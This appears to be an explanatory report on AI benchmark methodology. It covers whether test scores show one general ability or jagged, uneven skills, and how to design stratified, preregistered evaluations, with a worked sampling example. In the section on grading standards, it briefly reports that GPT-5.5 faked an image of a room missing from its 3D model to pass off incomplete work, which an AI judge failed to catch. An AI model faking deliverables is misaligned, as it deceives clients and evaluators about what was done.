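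| Remote Labor Index | Finished freelance projects | At least as good as the freelancer's work, and acceptable to a client | 2.5% | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
| Epoch AI's own work | Regular tasks of its staff | Share of an employee's requirements met | 65% (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) | 82% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| METR's time horizon | Mostly software tasks | Passing an automatic check | About 1 hour | Up to 27 hours |

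Model age explains very little of the gap between scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. The first results for both came out in autumn 2025, with best scores of 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. In later results, Fable 5 scored far lower on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects than GPT-5.4 did on GDPval, even though Fable 5 is the newer model.

The standards of success are also similar, because both tests compare the AI's work with a professional's. The tasks are therefore the most likely cause. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering activities that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web. Many of the freelance projects instead require a model to use specialist software for 3D design, video or sound.

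The freelance projects are longer too, with a mean of 28.9 hours compared with seven for GDPval. But length doesn't seem to be what makes them hard. The Center for AI Safety found that models' success on them did not fall as human completion time rose. The models could not do some jobs that a professional can do quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a video game, but they finished some long coding jobs in minutes. The center therefore chose not to calculate a time horizon for the Remote Labor Index. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that even on METR's own tasks, human time is a poor guide to difficulty for AI when the tasks take people between two and 30 minutes.

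A model's time horizon on one set of tasks may reveal little about its performance on other work. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, and the median project in the Remote Labor Index took a freelancer 11.5 hours. Opus 4.6 completed 4.2% of the projects, but would have completed roughly half if they had been like METR's tasks.

METR's more lenient standard accounts for part of this difference. If human reviewers rejected half of the work that passed METR's automatic checks, as maintainers did with SWE-bench, a 50% success rate would fall to 25%, which is still about six times the rate on freelance projects. This calculation is rough, because nobody has checked whether the SWE-bench rejection rate applies to METR's tasks, but it suggests that the choice of tasks matters more than the standard here.

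The grading standard can still change a score a great deal. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched human graders on older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 17.9% and Opus 4.8 18.8%, more than double the human graders' scores for both. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a room that was missing from its 3D model. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software, which AI systems are still weak at using. The AI judge ranked the AI models in nearly the same order as people did, so it may be good enough for comparing them, but not for estimating how much freelance work they can do.

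## Whether many tests show one general ability or an uneven profile

Newer AI models tend to beat older ones on every test of real work. This would happen if each model had a single general ability and the tests differed only in difficulty, but also if models had many separate abilities that were all improving at once. Results on a few hand-picked tests reveal a lot about untested tasks if one ability lies behind every score, but may reveal little about other kinds of task if there are many abilities.

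### Item response theory

Psychologists use item response theory to compare people who have answered different exam questions. It uses the standard formula that sets ability against difficulty, with a slope added:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

where P is the chance of a correct answer, θ is the person's ability, d is the question's difficulty and a is the slope. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The slope sets how sharply the question separates people above its difficulty from people below it. On a question with difficulty 1 and slope 2, a person with ability 2 succeeds 88% of the time and a person with ability 0 succeeds 12% of the time. With a slope of 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%.

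Nobody can observe ability or difficulty directly, so statisticians estimate them by finding the values that best fit a table of results. Suppose three AI models take two benchmarks, both with a slope of 1, and we set the difficulty of the easier benchmark at 0. Model A scores 50% on it, so A's ability is 0. Model B scores 88%, so B's ability is 2. B also scores 27% on the harder benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 3. Model C takes only the harder benchmark and scores 73%, so C's ability is 4.

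A and C have never taken the same test, but the method rates C four units higher. It also implies that C would score 98% on the easier benchmark, which nobody has checked. If AI ability is uneven across tasks, C's actual score could be much lower.

### One scale for 38 benchmarks

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) applied the formula to whole benchmarks, using a model's score in place of the chance of a correct answer. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They estimated GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and found that the leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

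Epoch AI uses the same approach, on a different scale, for its Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives GPT-4 a score of 126, GPT-5 a score of 150 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, a score of 162. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year.

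Ho and colleagues tested how much their result depended on the choice of benchmarks. They dropped some at random, recalculated the yearly progress, and repeated this 100 times. The median was 0.54 units, almost the same as the original 0.55, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The trend therefore does not depend on a few unusual benchmarks.

They also looked for signs that companies report scores on benchmarks that flatter their models. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks for which a leading company had published a score than on the others. This difference corresponds to two or three months of progress and could be due to chance.

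METR's time horizons, which were not among the 38 benchmarks, also support a general ability. The estimated abilities accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, while a typical single benchmark accounted for 62%. This is good evidence that the combined scale captures something beyond the scores used to build it. But METR's tasks are mostly about software, as are several of the benchmarks, so this is a weak test of the scale on unfamiliar work.

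### How alike the models are

Different benchmarks rank models in largely the same order. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, where 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order and around 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If skill at coding were unrelated to skill at mathematics, the second figure would be much lower.

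Some of this agreement comes only from comparing old models with new ones. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task. Suppose two models from 2024 score 20% and 30% on coding, and 30% and 20% on vision. Two models from 2026 score 70% and 80% on coding, and 80% and 70% on vision. In each year, the better coder is worse at vision. But the rank correlation across all four models is 0.6, because both newer models beat both older ones on everything. That correlation would badly mislead a customer choosing between two current models.

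Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal components analysis, which identifies the combinations of scores on which models differ most. It found one large component, which is consistent with general ability, and a second that barely stood out from noise. Models high on the second component are good at agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps by itself, but weak at vision and mathematics. Claude models often have this profile, hence the title.

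The same differences appear where the single scale predicts scores poorly. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than expected from its general ability. Several Claude models did worse than expected on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies concentrate on different skills.

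### Weaknesses that all models share

Correlations between tests compare models with one another, so they can't reveal a weakness that every model has. Suppose three models score 50%, 70% and 90% on algebra, and 10%, 30% and 50% on diagrams. The correlation is perfect, and a single ability explains the order of the models on both tests, yet every model scores 40 points lower on diagrams. An analysis using item response theory would assign the diagram test a higher difficulty. If people find the diagrams easier than the algebra, the models' abilities are uneven compared with people's, but the models' scores alone wouldn't show it.

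The unevenness does show up when people take the same tests. In 2026, analysts added human results to data of this kind and found that a single scale could not fit both people and models. Most people solve nearly all of the abstract puzzles in benchmarks such as ARC-AGI and do little better than guessing on GPQA's science questions, while many models do the reverse. The analysts therefore scored each test-taker on four abilities, which they interpreted as abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge, agentic work and skill at older question-and-answer tests. Using four abilities predicted missing scores much better than using one.

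At the end of August, the leading models were ahead of every human group on scientific knowledge but behind human experts on the puzzles. GPT-6 Astra's 95% on ARC-AGI-2 suggests that the gap on puzzles has since narrowed. The four abilities are uncertain because only 6% of the table of results was filled in. Without extra assumptions, such as experts being at least as good as other people at everything, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities.

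Some researchers think that AI agents have a spike of ability, meaning one kind of task at which they are far stronger than at others. One suggested spike is software work that is easy to check and needs few new ideas. A researcher looked for such a spike in METR's task set. GPT-5.4 rated each task on about 25 features, including how easily an agent could check its own score and how closely the task resembled common training material. The researcher then compared four models' success on each task with the success predicted from their time horizons. If the spike theories were right, the models should have beaten the predictions on tasks with the relevant features.

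There was almost no sign of this. Only one of the features, whether known approaches are enough to solve the task, had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, and that effect was barely significant and appeared on only one of three measures. The researcher still believes that the spike exists and suspects that it would be clearer outside METR's set, where nearly all the tasks are software problems that a computer can mark. This is a reasonable defence, because if agents are good at all tasks of that kind, comparing those tasks with each other will not reveal that agents do worse on other kinds. But the result still counts against simple accounts of which software tasks suit AI.

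### Measuring jaggedness directly

Researchers use "jagged" for several kinds of unevenness. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) defines jagged competence as strong performance combined with failures on particular inputs. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes "pockets" of high competence and "holes" of high error, which can lie close together. A benchmark average can hide this unevenness, because the holes may be inside a single benchmark.

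Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) instead compare a model with people in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. For each task, they calculate z, the number of standard deviations of the human scores by which the model's score is above or below the human average. They cap z at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one superhuman result can't dominate. The set of z values is the model's jaggedness profile, and their standard deviation is its jaggedness index. A model that is equally far above people, or equally far below them, on every task has an index of zero.

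The worked example uses AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it on the puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did better on both, at 2.29 above average in mathematics and 0.47 above on the puzzles. Its index was 0.91, which means its performance was also more even.

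Morris and colleagues offer these figures only to illustrate the method, and leave real estimates to future research. With two tasks, the index is half the distance between two z values, so a different pair could easily give a different trend. The maximum possible scores can also affect the index. The human average on AIME was 6.24 out of 15, with a standard deviation of 3.5, so full marks would give a z of 2.50. Full marks on the puzzles would give 1.57. A model that got everything right would therefore have an index of 0.47, despite having no weakness on either test. The two z values also use different human baselines, since the mathematics score is relative to experts and the puzzle score is relative to people in general.

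Research on creativity shows that a model can be strong in one ability and weaker in another with the same name. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) found that models' rankings changed between general and scientific creativity. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) examined short tests that psychologists use on people. The Divergent Association Task, in which test-takers list words with meanings as different as possible, predicted how well models did at creative writing. The Remote Associates Test, in which they find a word that links several others, mostly reflected general capability. No test significantly predicted how varied a model's output was, a pattern the paper calls "jagged creativity". Some comparisons, such as the one with scientific ideas, included only 20 to 22 models, so the study could have missed weak relationships.

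### Rating what each question demands

A profile by subject can mislead, because a model that scores 70% on logic questions and 50% on history questions may just have been given easier logic questions. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to correct for this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* by rating each question on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. The scales cover kinds of reasoning and knowledge, as well as features such as how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and on a sample its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

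To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues use only the questions on which no other demand is rated higher. They fit a curve of the model's success rate against the level of demand and define ability as the level at which success falls to 50%. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. It answered 62% of the roughly 3,800 questions correctly. Adding enough copies of the hardest questions would lower that average below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3 because the success rate at each level would be the same.

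This protects the measure against one selection effect, since a tester can include too many or too few hard questions without changing the result much. It doesn't protect against adversarial filtering, because removing the level-4 questions that the model got right would lower its estimated ability. It also doesn't help if something outside the 18 scales makes a question hard for AI.

The 15 models in the study ranged from Babbage-002, which answered 10% of all questions correctly, to OpenAI's o1, which answered 84%. Abilities rose unevenly across these models. Knowledge depended mainly on model size, while reasoning models made their clearest gains in logic, quantitative work, identifying relevant information and understanding what other people think. The test had too few hard questions to find the limits of the best models, which succeeded fairly often even at level 5. It would be far too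 easy for the leading models of late 2026.

Cambridge Judge Business School, reporting on the study's publication in *Nature* on 1 April 2026, says the profiles help explain contradictory claims about whether AI can reason. The people who made those claims had used tests that demanded very different levels of reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues then used the ratings to predict whether a model would answer a particular question correctly. Given one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the predictor gave the first a higher chance of success 84% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 81% for unseen tasks and 75% for whole unseen benchmarks. Predicting from a model's average score would do no better than guessing, because every question would get the same chance of success.

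So a profile helps predict performance on new tasks, but less so as the tasks become less familiar. The drop to 75% was largest for reasoning models, which now lead the field. The unseen benchmarks also had written questions and definite answers, so predictions about a week of office work could be much worse.

### Ten domains of ability

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult. They test for it by profiling an AI's abilities in ten domains from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which uses research on people to sort mental abilities into broad groups. Each domain is worth up to 10 points, for a total of 100.

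| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled, but three domains did not improve. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for storing long-term memories, which Hendrycks and colleagues single out as a critical deficit. The profile also became less even. The standard deviation of the ten domain scores, each taken as a percentage of full marks, rose from 27 points to 31. Morris and colleagues' example showed Gemini becoming more even, but it compared other models on two tasks, so the results don't conflict. They show that whether AI is getting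 less jagged depends on which tasks are counted.

As of August 2026, the project's website still listed only these two models. Proving more theorems could not raise a newer model's mathematics score above 10, so any further rise in the total would have to come from the other domains.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up domain scores, because a high score in one domain can hide a complete lack of ability in another. The objection is sound for tasks that need every ability at once. For example, a model that can't store memories may fail at a project that takes months, even if it is good at mathematics. But the obvious alternative, a geometric mean, multiplies the scores together, so it would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a total of zero and hide all the progress between them. The missing memory may not matter to a user who wants a single question answered, and for that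 user the table of domain scores is more useful than either total.

### What a collection of benchmarks leaves out

Benchmark scores correlate strongly enough that a new model that beats its rivals on several benchmarks will probably do well on the next one of a similar kind, so testers can save money by not running them all. The evidence for a general ability is weaker for tasks that nobody has made into a benchmark.

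Epoch AI prioritizes benchmarks that test economically valuable tasks, that researchers widely use and that models have not yet mastered. The ones it runs itself must also be easy to run. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the collection probably leans toward areas such as mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks are far from covering all economically useful work. Zhou and colleagues found that most of the benchmarks they rated required no spatial reasoning or understanding of other people, and that only about 300 questions were available to measure the latter.

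Random subsets of existing benchmarks can't correct for this. Suppose researchers have built benchmarks for half of the tasks in a population, and models improve by 0.55 units a year on those tasks and by 0.1 on the rest. Every random subset of the benchmarks will give about 0.55, although the population average is about 0.33. If models were improving by 1 unit a year on the other tasks, the subsets would still give about 0.55, but the population average would be about 0.78. Tasks without benchmarks have a weight of zero in the covariance formula, so resampling the other tasks can't show how models do on them.

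Omissions from a set of benchmarks could make AI look more or less capable than it is. Work that depends on long-term memory or on dealing with people is hard to turn into a benchmark, and models may be weak at it. But choosing benchmarks that models have not mastered leaves out many things they already do well.

Evidence from outside the collection is scarce, but it suggests that a model's general ability can be a poor predictor of how well it does particular work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch AI's index, but Fable did much better on Epoch's own work.

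## How to design a test that shows the shape of ability

Few benchmark designers choose all their questions at random, and few report how uncertain their scores are. *Measuring what Matters*, a review by 29 experts, covers 445 language-model benchmarks from papers at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Designers used only random sampling in 7.0% of the benchmarks and only questions that were already available in 12.3%. More than half of the benchmarks relied at least partly on targeted sampling, in which designers map out a range of tasks and then pick from it by judgement. Only 16.0% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results.

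These figures are approximate, because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a missing uncertainty estimate doesn't make a result wrong. A 40-point gap between two models on 1,000 questions is clearly real, but a 3-point gap on 50 questions could easily be luck.

Newer audits have found similar gaps. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results on 635 benchmarks. About 96.5% of the records lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length. None linked to a preregistration, a plan that testers file before they run a test. When several organisations measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of cases, though some of these differences may be due to chance. *FlyAOC* (2026) lists several influential benchmarks for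 AI agents, including SWE-bench, that published scores without confidence intervals. Running agents is expensive, which discourages testers from repeating their runs.

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 72,342 tasks from 43 agent benchmarks with the work people do in the United States. The tasks were concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of employment. Management made up 1.4% of the tasks and legal work 0.3%, although most of the work in both fields is digital. Larger benchmarks didn't always cover more fields of work. GDPval's 220 public tasks covered 47.8% of the fields, while SWE-bench's 2,294 covered 13.0%.

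Governments have begun to publish advice for testers. NIST invited comments on a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* that July. This guidance helps testers choose among existing benchmarks, but doesn't cover how to build one.

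### From the claim to the groups

A tester should start by writing down the claim and the task population it covers. For the invented list of 1,000 open problems, the claim could be that the model solves a certain percentage of the list with one attempt and up to $300 per problem. The International Network also tells evaluators to define what they are measuring, and what they are leaving out, before they run anything. Otherwise they can fit the claim to the result. If a model did well on algebra and badly on geometry, they could report that it was good at algebra without mentioning that they had set out to test mathematics.

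The second step is to write down the sampling frame and the kinds of tasks it leaves out, so that readers don't apply the score to those tasks.

The O*NET database of occupations is one possible frame for office work. Wang and colleagues identified 5,806 task descriptions in it that involve using a computer. But a typical description is only a phrase, such as "prepare adjusting journal entries". Somebody has to turn it into a test question, and they may pick a version that suits the model or is easy to mark.

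Next, the tester groups the problems on the list by kind, by how hard they are for people and by how much attention they have received. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. It prevents a small group from being left out of the test by chance and a good average from hiding a weakness. A simple random sample of 68 problems from the invented list would contain only three or four famous ones on average, and about 3% of the time it would contain none.

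The tester has to form the groups before seeing any results, and can't have too many. Three kinds of problem, three levels of difficulty and three levels of attention would make 27 groups, so a test of 300 problems would have only about 11 in each. Ratings of what each problem demands could help the tester decide which divisions matter most.

### Drawing the problems and recording the attempts

Within each group, the tester draws problems at random and records each one's chance of selection. This keeps the tester's taste, and any knowledge of what the model does well, from affecting the score. A dishonest tester could still repeat the draw until it produced a favourable set. *SlowLab* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents run a year of simulated experiments, guarded against this by committing in advance to the seed, the number that determines a random draw, and recording a code computed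 from it. The code doesn't reveal the seed, but anyone who later sees the seed can check that the two match.

Before the first attempt, the tester also fixes the list of problems, the budget and the number of attempts, as Adamczewski and Bloom did for FrontierMath Erdős. This prevents the tester from running the test many times and keeping the best run, or stopping as soon as the score looks good. SlowLab's software would not start the main run unless 167 files matched the versions the team had locked.

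Choices made during development can still affect the result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) therefore asks researchers to disclose their trial runs, including how many prompts they tried. Someone who tests 15 prompts and registers one of them may have chosen it because it gave the result they expected.

The tester then reports every attempt, including those that fail for technical reasons, which prevents reporting bias. The tester needs a rule for technical failures in advance. *AstroAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark on planning space missions, counted one attempt as a zero because it failed before the model started. The SlowLab team instead resumed seven attempts after connections dropped, and disclosed this. Either rule is reasonable, but a tester who decides case by case could rerun only the attempts that were going badly. Reporting every attempt also goes further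 than the Advisory Group's rule for mathematics, which covers only failures on comparable problems.

Finally, the tester publishes the success rate for each group before giving any total, so that readers don't assume the model is equally good at everything. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) uses 615 questions to measure both the average share of the marking criteria that a model meets and the share of questions on which it meets all of them. Testers can calculate both scores for each discipline and type of question. Readers can then tell whether a model with a middling average does half of every task or all of half the tasks.

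### The procedure on 1,000 problems

In the invented population, the tester draws 150 of the 700 neglected problems, 100 of the 250 studied ones and all 50 famous ones. The model gets one attempt at each. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the results exactly match its true chances of success.

| Group | Share of list | Drawn | Solved | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected | 70% | 150 | 18 | 12% | 8% to 18% |
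| Studied | 25% | 100 | 4 | 4% | 1.6% to 10% |
| Famous | 5% | 50 | 1 | 2% | 0.4% to 10.5% |

The model solves 23 of the 300 problems, a raw rate of 7.7%. This is too low as an estimate for the whole list, because the tester deliberately drew a larger share of the famous and studied problems. Carnegie Mellon University's *Stratified Samples* (2012) gives the standard correction, which multiplies each group's rate by its share of the list and adds the results:

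0.70 × 12% + 0.25 × 4% + 0.05 × 2% = 9.5%

We can also count how many problems on the list each drawn problem represents. A neglected problem represents 700/150, or about 4.7, a studied one represents 2.5, and a famous one represents only itself. The solved problems, 18 neglected, 4 studied and 1 famous, therefore represent 84, 10 and 1 problems on the list, or 95 out of 1,000.

The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the truth. It is the square root of the sum of W²p(1 − p)/n over the groups, where W is a group's share of the list, p is its success rate and n is the number of problems drawn from it. Here the standard error is 1.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 6% to 13%. The neglected problems account for 93% of the variance, the quantity under the square root.

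With only one success in 50 attempts, the model's average chance of solving famous problems could plausibly be well below its chance on studied ones, or more than twice as high. The evidence that it does worse on famous problems than on neglected ones is stronger. If it were equally good at both, the famous group would have at most one of the 19 successes only about one time in 40. The intervals in the table use Wilson's method, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* recommends for small samples. In that paper's simulations with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

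The list has no more famous problems, so the tester can narrow that interval only by running the model on the same 50 again. If five attempts at each problem produced 5 successes in 250 attempts, the interval would shrink to between 0.9% and 4.6%.

### How many problems to draw from each group

Dividing the 300 problems differently among the groups could have given a more precise total. Adding one problem to the n already drawn from a group reduces the variance of the total by W²S²/(n(n + 1)), where S is the standard deviation of results within the group. The tester should therefore keep adding problems wherever this reduction is largest. This makes the number drawn from each group proportional to the group's size times its standard deviation, a rule that *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces to the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1934.

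On the invented list, Neyman's rule would select 241 neglected problems, 52 studied ones and 7 famous ones. This would reduce the standard error of the total score from 1.9 points to 1.6. But the model would fail all seven famous problems 87% of the time, so the tester would learn almost nothing about that group. A better ability profile is worth the extra 0.3 points of standard error.

Neyman's rule also requires the standard deviations, which the tester has to guess or estimate from a trial. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) contrasts it with proportional allocation, which requires only the size of each group. With proportional allocation, the tester would draw 210, 75 and 15 problems here.

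Dividing the problems into groups makes the estimate of the total score only a little more precise unless the tester knows where results vary most. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports an experiment in which proportional allocation, which samples each group in proportion to its size, reduced the mean squared error by only about 9% compared with a simple random sample. Using a smaller model's answers to predict where results would vary reduced it by about 16%. For the invented list, a simple random sample of 300 would have a standard error of 1.7 points, slightly smaller than that of the design in the table. The main reason to use groups is to find out how the model does on each one.

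### Finding weaknesses inside a group

Groups show only the differences that the tester thought to look for. To find others, the tester can pair each hard question with an easy one on the same subject. Say a model solves 60 of 100 hard questions and 90 of their easy partners. If it can solve a hard question only when it can also solve the easy partner, it will never solve just the hard one. If the two results are independent, it will do so in about six pairs. The averages are the same in both cases, so the tester has to look at the pairs. The tester should also choose the easy questions at random, because picking the ones the model is most likely to get wrong would exaggerate how often it fails.

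Near-variants, which change the numbers, names or wording of existing questions, can show whether a model has learned a method or remembers an answer. *Measuring what Matters* notes that models did significantly worse on new questions resembling GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, probably because GSM8K questions were in their training data.

If a tester makes variants only of the problems a model solved, the model's score will probably fall because of regression to the mean, even if it memorised nothing. The tester should therefore also rerun the original problems, since only a lower score on the variants than on the rerun would suggest memorisation.

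Software can also produce misleading differences. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined tests that alter benchmark questions to see whether the scores hold up. They found that software details not visible in the published numbers could create apparent findings. None of their own results, from two models and five safety benchmarks, counted as confirmed under their six-point check. Publishing the variants and the code would let others look for such faults.

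Repeated runs separate consistent failures from occasional ones. In AstroAgentBench, one system averaged 43.8, 26.9 and 34.0 on three runs of the same five problems. It got full marks on one problem every time, but on another it scored 64 once and zero twice. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of 100 software tasks, runs each model five times per task and counts both the tasks the model solves at least once and those it solves all five times.

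ExpertCrowd-SWE also calculates one interval for variation between runs and another for the choice of tasks. Confusing the two can badly mislead readers. If a model always solves the same 50 tasks and always fails the other 50, its score never changes between runs, so the first interval has zero width. The second extends about 10 points either side of 50%, because a different 100 tasks could have given a different score.

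The test should also include some questions chosen without checking how models do on them. Adversarial filtering puts the models used as filters at a disadvantage and leaves out most of what they can do. A designer who wants a hard test can set aside 200 questions at random before filtering the rest, and publish separate scores for the two sets. If a model scores 15% on the filtered questions and 70% on the unfiltered ones, readers will know not to take 15% as its general level.

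### When to use a curated set

A curated set is appropriate when the claim is about particular problems, or about whether a system can do something at all. To find out whether a model can help someone make a dangerous chemical, a safety team should pick the most revealing tasks, because few questions in a random sample of chemistry would test that ability. A mathematician may care about only ten specific conjectures. Curated questions of medium difficulty are also an efficient way to compare two models on that kind of question.

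The label should state who chose the problems, from what list and by what rule. It should also state whether the choosers had seen any model's results and what the score applies to. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) sets a good example by describing its 62 AI systems as "a curated analytic sample, not a population estimate". A label for FrontierMath Erdős could read, "68 of 652 open Erdős problems, chosen by one mathematician for interest and difficulty. The score applies only to these 68."

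A tester can also combine a curated set with a random sample. In the worked example, the test includes all 50 famous problems, as the mathematician wanted. They don't distort the total because they form their own group, which counts for 5% of the total. The same would work for any list of favourites, as long as the tester draws the other problems at random and gives each group its proper weight.

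### Objections to random sampling

Nobody has a list of all the tasks that AI might do, so no sample can support a claim about AI ability in general. A tester therefore needs to make a narrower claim. The tester can also draw from two lists with different gaps, such as open problems from journals and open problems that mathematicians submit in a survey. Similar results on both would make it less likely that the gaps affect the results, though both lists might leave out the same kinds of problem.

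Random problems may also be dull, as Bloom's criticism of the full Erdős list suggests. But a tester can ask experts before the test how important each problem is, then publish a second success rate weighted by their answers. If a studied problem counts five times as much as a neglected one, and a famous problem 20 times as much, the invented model's rate falls from 9.5% to 5.2%. Readers can use whichever figure fits their question.

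Some problems on any long list will be ill-posed, with no clear question to answer. When an Erdős problem contained several possible questions, Adamczewski and Bloom used the one that Bloom thought best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest. For a random sample, someone who hasn't seen the model's answers should remove the ill-posed problems, and the tester should publish how many were removed.

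Marro and colleagues allow a question to be removed after models have answered it if a check confirms that the question was faulty, and they analyse those cases separately. They also drop cases that the human judges can't resolve, which is riskier. If the judges most often fail to resolve the hardest questions, the remaining ones will make the models look better than they are.

Marking takes a lot of work when only experts can do it. The organisers of First Proof, for example, would have to repeat the refereeing for each new system. Marro and colleagues reduce this work by using AI models to look for errors and asking people to judge only specific claims, such as whether a counterexample refutes one step of a proof. An answer that passes may still contain an error that the models missed.

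Automatic marking is even cheaper, but the International Network warns that it can lead testers to test things that are easy for a machine to score. It recommends checking automatic marks against human judgements on a representative sample. A tester could also use fewer problems. With 100 instead of 300, in the same proportions, the standard error on the invented list would rise from 1.9 points to 3.3, still less than half the 7-point error from the mathematician's choice of famous problems.

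Published questions can leak into training data, so testers often keep some private, as NIST does in its new testing programme. A long sampling frame also helps, because testers can draw a new sample for each round. After the first test on the invented list, 550 neglected and 150 studied problems would remain unused. The famous problems would all have been used, so later rounds would have to reuse them and drop any whose solutions had appeared.

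### Questions to ask about a headline count

A reader who sees that an AI system has solved 100 problems can ask:

- How many problems did it attempt, and how many times did it try each one?
- Who chose the problems, from what list, and did they already know how any model would do?
- Did the testers fix the list, the budget and the number of attempts before they started?
- Who or what checked the answers, and could the solutions have been in the training data?
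- How much did the failed attempts cost, and how much did people help?
- What is the success rate for each kind of problem, and how many problems is it based on?
- Does the headline make a claim about tasks that were never on the list?
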